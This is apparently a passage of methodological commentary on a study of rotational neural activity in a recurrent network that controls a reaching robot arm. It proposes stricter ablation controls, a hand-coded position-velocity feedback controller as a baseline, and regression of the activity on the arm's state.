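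They argue that the rotations help the arm correct its course. When they fed only the main rotating component of the activity into the output layer, the arm moved roughly at right angles to the direction of the reach. Disconnecting the units that contributed most to the rotation increased the reaching error more than disconnecting random units did. The units they chose were probably also among the most active, so random units with similar activity would have been a stricter comparison. Clear rotations and accurate reaching also appeared at about the same point in training, after some 2,000 episodes.

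Chen and colleagues compared the controller with networks without recurrence, surrogate data and randomly pruned networks, but not with a hand-coded controller. The two-term feedback law would be a simple one to try. The robot doesn't measure velocity, so the program would have to store the last position and subtract it from the current one. If the program's activity rotated as strongly as the network's on the same reaches, the rotation would be a consequence of steering a moving arm by its position and velocity, and finding it in the network would not identify what training had produced. The network's rotation could still be real, and the arm could still depend on it, since the velocity term is half of the rotation in the hand-coded law and without it the object would swing forever.

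Kalidindi and colleagues used a linear model to predict the rotating activity of their recurrent network from its sensory inputs. The R² was 0.99, so the inputs accounted for almost all the activity in those planes. Chen and colleagues could make the same prediction for the robot from the arm's position and velocity. Any rotation the model left unexplained, especially before the arm began to move, would be a better candidate for rotation that the network generates itself.
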